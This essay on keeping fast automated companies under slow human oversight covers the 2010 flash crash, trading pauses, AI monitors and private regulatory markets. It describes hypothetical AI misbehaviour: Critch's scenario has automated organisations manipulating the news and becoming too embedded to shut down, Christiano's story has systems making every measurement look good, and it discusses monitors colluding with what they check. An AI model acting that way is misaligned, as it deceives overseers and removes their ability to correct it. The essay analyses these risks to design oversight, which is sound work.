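However many decisions a company makes, it can stay close to its owners' wishes if reviews come often enough. With one decision an hour, a thorough weekly review keeps fidelity above 98%. At one decision a second, the same review comes after about 600,000 decisions, which is far too late. Critch's boards cancel meetings that serve as these reviews, so they lengthen the gap between reviews just as the company is speeding up.

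Critch thinks that in some circumstances it is more realistic to keep correcting slightly misaligned systems than to fully align them. One of his readers called this approach "safety via constant vigilance" and thought it might explain much of Critch's disagreement with Christiano, who would rather fix the cause of the misalignment. Under either approach, reviewers can correct only the errors they recognise.

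### The crash of 6 May 2010

The US flash crash is the best-documented case of automated systems acting faster than the people in charge of them could respond. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it in a joint report.

1. At 2:32 p.m., with prices already falling, a mutual fund company began an automated sale of 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to account for 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price.
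2. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, which led the program to sell faster.
3. Between 2:41 and 2:45, the price of the contracts fell by more than 5%.
4. At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Pressure to sell eased and buyers returned. The price steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to recover.
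5. Individual shares remained in trouble for longer. Many firms' trading systems had reached their own preset limits and shut themselves off, which left few buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

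The regulators published their full explanation 147 days later, and even that was incomplete. In 2015, US prosecutors accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing huge orders that he meant to cancel. The five-second pause had worked without anybody understanding the cause, because the exchange had decided in advance that such a price movement was reason enough to pause trading.

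Thirty-five days after the flash crash of May 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a trial rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. A permanent system, which prevents trades outside a moving band of prices, began to replace the trial in April 2013. The system took almost three years to write, but computers could apply it immediately. Slow institutions can therefore control fast machines if they know beforehand what to measure and what level is dangerous.

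The design of the pause matters too. The Chicago pause stopped everyone in that market at once, so nobody lost business by waiting. The firms that shut off their own systems protected themselves but made the market worse for everyone else. The price bands introduced later set off nearly 1,300 halts on 24 August 2015, mostly in exchange-traded funds, and the halts made it harder for traders to value those funds.

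In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch cites the sociologist Charles Perrow on "tightly coupled" systems, in which trouble in one part spreads before anyone can contain it. Critch suggests that tight coupling tends to produce more of itself, because people often patch its problems with further tight connections. A pause instead puts some slack back into the system.

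### Why the Production Web sets off no alarm

A share price is a single public number that anyone can compare with its value a minute earlier. In the Production Web scenario, goods are cheap and plentiful, so an automatic monitor tracking familiar economic indicators would detect no problem.

In Critch's fastest story, officials have even less information. From about day 90, some of the automated organisations run anonymous news sites. They use them to leak true information about companies, which makes those companies more willing to deal with them, and later to surround the public with favourable news. Only well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance powers notice how much of the economy is changing hands. Some officials worry, but governments respond slowly and without much coordination because, unlike a pandemic, the change seems to be making people richer. The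 organisations take 150 days to strike deals with almost every major company, about as long as the regulators took to explain a crash that lasted minutes.

But speed doesn't fully explain the failure, because governments have years to respond in the slower versions. In the version with automated banks, governments even demand regular reports on how companies' spending will benefit society. Critch says it doesn't matter how or when governments and banks fall behind, as long as they eventually do. He assumes in his story that they will, and a government that found a good early signal could prove him wrong.

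An alarm based on physical measures, such as the amount of farmland or clean water left, would have to go off early. If companies' use of water doubles every year and it takes three years to pass a law and close the plants, the alarm has to sound when they are using an eighth of the safe amount. If use doubles every six months, it has to sound at one sixty-fourth, when the companies can truthfully reply that there is plenty of water left.

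Waiting for stronger evidence can make a shutdown harder to carry out. In the version with automated banks, by the time people ask for a shutdown, their governments can't carry it out without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. A useful alarm would therefore have to measure dependence as well as damage. Regular shutdown drills are one way to measure dependence.

### Slowing the companies down

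A government can reduce the number of decisions that companies make before it responds, rather than speed up the regulator. For example, it can require a person to sign off each important decision. But someone who spends five minutes on each can review 96 in an eight-hour day, so a company that makes 10,000 such decisions a day would need 105 reviewers. A single reviewer would have less than three seconds for each, too little time to assess the decision properly.

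The law could require signatures only for the largest decisions. A company could then split a large purchase into many small ones, as people split bank deposits to stay below the reporting threshold. Officials could count related purchases together, but in the Production Web it may be very hard to tell which purchases are related.

A cap on total use is harder to avoid. A city that allows industry to take no more than a fifth of a river can install valves that close at that level, whatever the companies planned to do with the water. As with the pause in Chicago, people set the limit slowly and a machine enforces it quickly. But a cap protects only what somebody thought to list, and a company with a lot of money will lobby to raise the limit.

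Pauses work best when nobody can avoid them by trading elsewhere. In 2010, the New York Stock Exchange had its own mode for slowing trading in volatile shares, but traders could send orders to other exchanges that did not slow down. The American rules that followed applied to all the exchanges. No one has comparable authority over every country that might host an automated factory. Amodei's proposed waiting period has the same weakness because it would bind only companies under American law.

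Hadfield proposes a registration system that could let governments cut off the market for dangerous AI systems. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government, and AI agents that do business would also need to be registered. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using a model without checking its registration, and they might have to check each time their software called the model. If officials found a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and the model would quickly lose its customers. Officials might still need months to decide on a suspension, but enforcement could follow almost immediately.

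Suspending an agent would be a strong tool early on, because an agent that nobody may deal with can't earn money. It would be much weaker against companies that had begun to trade mainly with one another, because those companies would also be the buyers responsible for checking, and some would be in countries that did not require it. A government would also hesitate to suspend an agent that ran the country's food supply.

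Human organisations sometimes get around slow decision-making by letting almost anyone stop the work. Critch recommends learning from high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. On the deck of an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can halt a landing without asking permission. An automated plant could give its inspectors and remaining workers the same power. But a company whose staff often stop production may lose customers to one whose staff don't, a pressure that navies don't face.

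### Using AI to check AI

If people are too slow to check automated companies, perhaps other AI systems can do it. In 2014, Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, described his dream of regulators watching the global flow of money on monitors in close to real time. Hadfield and Clark think AI is so fast and complex that regulators will almost certainly need AI of their own.

The critics and monitors in Drexler's open agencies might collude with the systems they check. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he replies that collusion requires cooperation towards a shared improper goal, and that developers can make this difficult by training the systems differently, limiting their communication and giving them opposing tasks. Since no single component has to be trustworthy, he argues, people can use checkers as capable as the systems they check.

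If each of five monitors misses a tenth of bad decisions, and they fail independently, all five will miss only one bad decision in 100,000. But suppose that one bad decision in 100 falls in a blind spot that all five share, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data. Then at least one in 100 will get through, about a thousand times as many. Drexler's argument therefore depends on the diversity he emphasizes, and somebody has to test how diverse the monitors are.

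Checking is easiest when people can say exactly what they want. Drexler expects AI to write software along with a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. A simple program can check the proof quickly, however clever the system that wrote it. This could remove many ordinary software faults from automated companies, but nobody can specify exactly what an economy must do to keep serving people.

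Automatic checking can leave people with more work. If a monitor checks a million decisions a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises 1,000 false alarms a day. If each takes an hour to investigate, that is full-time work for 125 people. Faster detection alone may not save much time. If officials need three months to notice a problem, five to understand it and twelve to act, a monitor that detects it within a minute shortens the total only from 20 months to 17.

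Something similar is happening in science. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who estimated on average that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. These findings rely on scientists' own impressions, and laboratories differ from regulators, but an agency's backlog could easily grow in the same way if it receives AI-written warnings faster than it can investigate them.

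The effort to repair PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, tested defenders' speed more directly. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that researchers had found two critical flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, but word of the flaws had leaked early. Website owners still had to install the fixes, and attackers might use AI to exploit the flaws in the meantime. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

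Those organisations in effect imposed a pause on themselves to give their staff time. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation. The defenders seem to have coped, at least in the first few days. But they knew exactly what was wrong and already had a tested repair, advantages that regulators of the Production Web would lack.

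Drexler leaves the choice among plans to people, which is safe if the important choices are few and people can recognise them. He also expects AI to bypass inflexible organisations entirely, and companies would want to bypass a government department that takes six months to approve something. His monitors would also have to work for someone. If they work for the company's owner, they will look for threats to the owner and have no reason to report a practice that is profitable for the company but bad for everyone else.

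A week after Critch's story, Christiano published one in which people do rely on automated checking. Each time something visibly goes wrong, they improve their monitoring, and for a while this works. Eventually the systems learn to make every measurement look good while the real situation gets worse. Critics with opposing tasks would make this harder, as long as at least one of them could tell what was really happening despite the measurements.

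### Private regulators with public targets

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a market in regulation, an idea that Critch endorses. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a market would regulate. A government would license several private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. It would set the results it wanted, and each regulator would work out how to achieve them, using rules, inspections or AI tools of its own. A regulator whose clients missed the targets could lose its licence.

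In a worked example on biological weapons, the government sets up an expert group and announces a date by which developers of the most advanced models must have a contract with a licensed testing company. To get a licence, a testing company has to convince the experts that its methods give high confidence that a model won't help terrorists produce dangerous toxins. The experts keep re-examining the methods and may add precise measures later. If a new attack appears, testing companies can change their tests overnight without waiting for a legislature.

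Using private regulators could speed up both rule-making and enforcement. Hadfield and Clark also expect it to attract investment and skilled engineers that governments struggle to get. They point out that a government might have to supervise five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 AI companies. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience but, in principle, not by being lax, because all of them would have to meet the same targets.

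In practice they might be tempted. Suppose that being lax raises a private regulator's yearly profit by a fraction *g*, but brings a probability *q* each year that the government finds out and cancels its licence for good. If the regulator discounts future profit at a rate *r* a year, it does better by being lax whenever

*g* > *q*/*r*.

With a discount rate of 10% and a 5% yearly chance of losing its licence, a private regulator gains from being lax if this raises its profit by more than half. If the chance is 30%, its profit would have to quadruple. The market therefore depends on a government that monitors regulators closely and is willing to cancel licences. Hadfield accepts that private regulators can fall under the influence of the companies they regulate, but thinks this is probably no more likely than with public regulators, since a private regulator would lose all its income if caught.

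That threat is less credible when there are few regulators. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, collapsed after the Enron scandal, leaving four. In 2005, US prosecutors settled with one of those four, KPMG, instead of charging it, amid fears about losing another. Only a handful of companies may develop the most advanced AI, and Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies are too few to support a competitive market of regulators. Wall Street has long used a private regulator, FINRA, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, but FINRA has a monopoly over the brokers it regulates.

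Hadfield and Clark offer two failures as warnings. In both, a government relied on private companies' checks without supervising them well enough. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to securities that later collapsed, and the law shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration allowed Boeing employees to carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people.

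Rare disasters and shared resources are harder still. If the target is to prevent an event that might happen once in fifty years, nearly every private regulator will appear to succeed until the event happens. Targets for individual companies would not protect a shared river. Hadfield and Clark come close to a solution when they suggest measuring how much each regulator of self-driving cars contributes to traffic congestion. A government could likewise give each private regulator a fixed share of the river for all its clients combined, and cancel its licence if they took more.

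### The first laws

No country has a full regulatory market for AI, but three American states passed laws in 2026 that would create parts of one.

Virginia acted first. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, announced in April that the governor had signed a law ordering a study of how such verification might work. The bill had passed the two chambers by 84 votes to 14 and 40 to 0.

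Illinois went further in July with a law that will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they are complying with it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have suitable experience and access to all the necessary material, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), and developers must keep the unredacted reports for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement later, according to WSGR Data Advisor, another law firm's site.

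California passed two AI auditing laws in September. One sets up a framework for verification organisations, and the other creates a state register of auditors. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while a software industry association objected that California was creating its own system before national and international standards had settled.

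| State | What the law does | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Orders a study of independent verifiers | Legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027 |
| Illinois | Requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year | Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start later |
| California | Sets criteria for verifiers and creates a register of AI auditors | Auditors must register by January 2029 |

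The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer follows the law and its own safety plans, whereas Hadfield and Clark's regulators would compete to find the best way of reaching a result set by the state. The Great American AI Act, a federal bill that DLA Piper described in July as a discussion draft, is closer to Hadfield and Clark's model because the federal government would license and oversee the verification organisations that large developers hired.

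Rule-making can be slow even when the aim is to speed it up. Hadfield and Clark first released their proposal in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI's GPT-2. California's register is due nine years after that. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the new auditors to the accounting firms that check companies' finances, but those firms can draw on long-established standards. The only generally recognised framework for AI risk in the United States is a voluntary one from 2023.

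Independent oversight could also be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used $400,000 worth of AI computing to investigate the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that OpenAI paid for the credits. A small organisation that needs such sums from the company it is investigating would find it hard to work without that company's goodwill, though this doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

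An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often falsely reported that plants met the standard. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Illinois, by contrast, lets AI developers hire their own auditors. Random assignment would be easy to add, but repeating the measurements would be more difficult, because an AI model's risks are much harder to measure than the smoke from a chimney.
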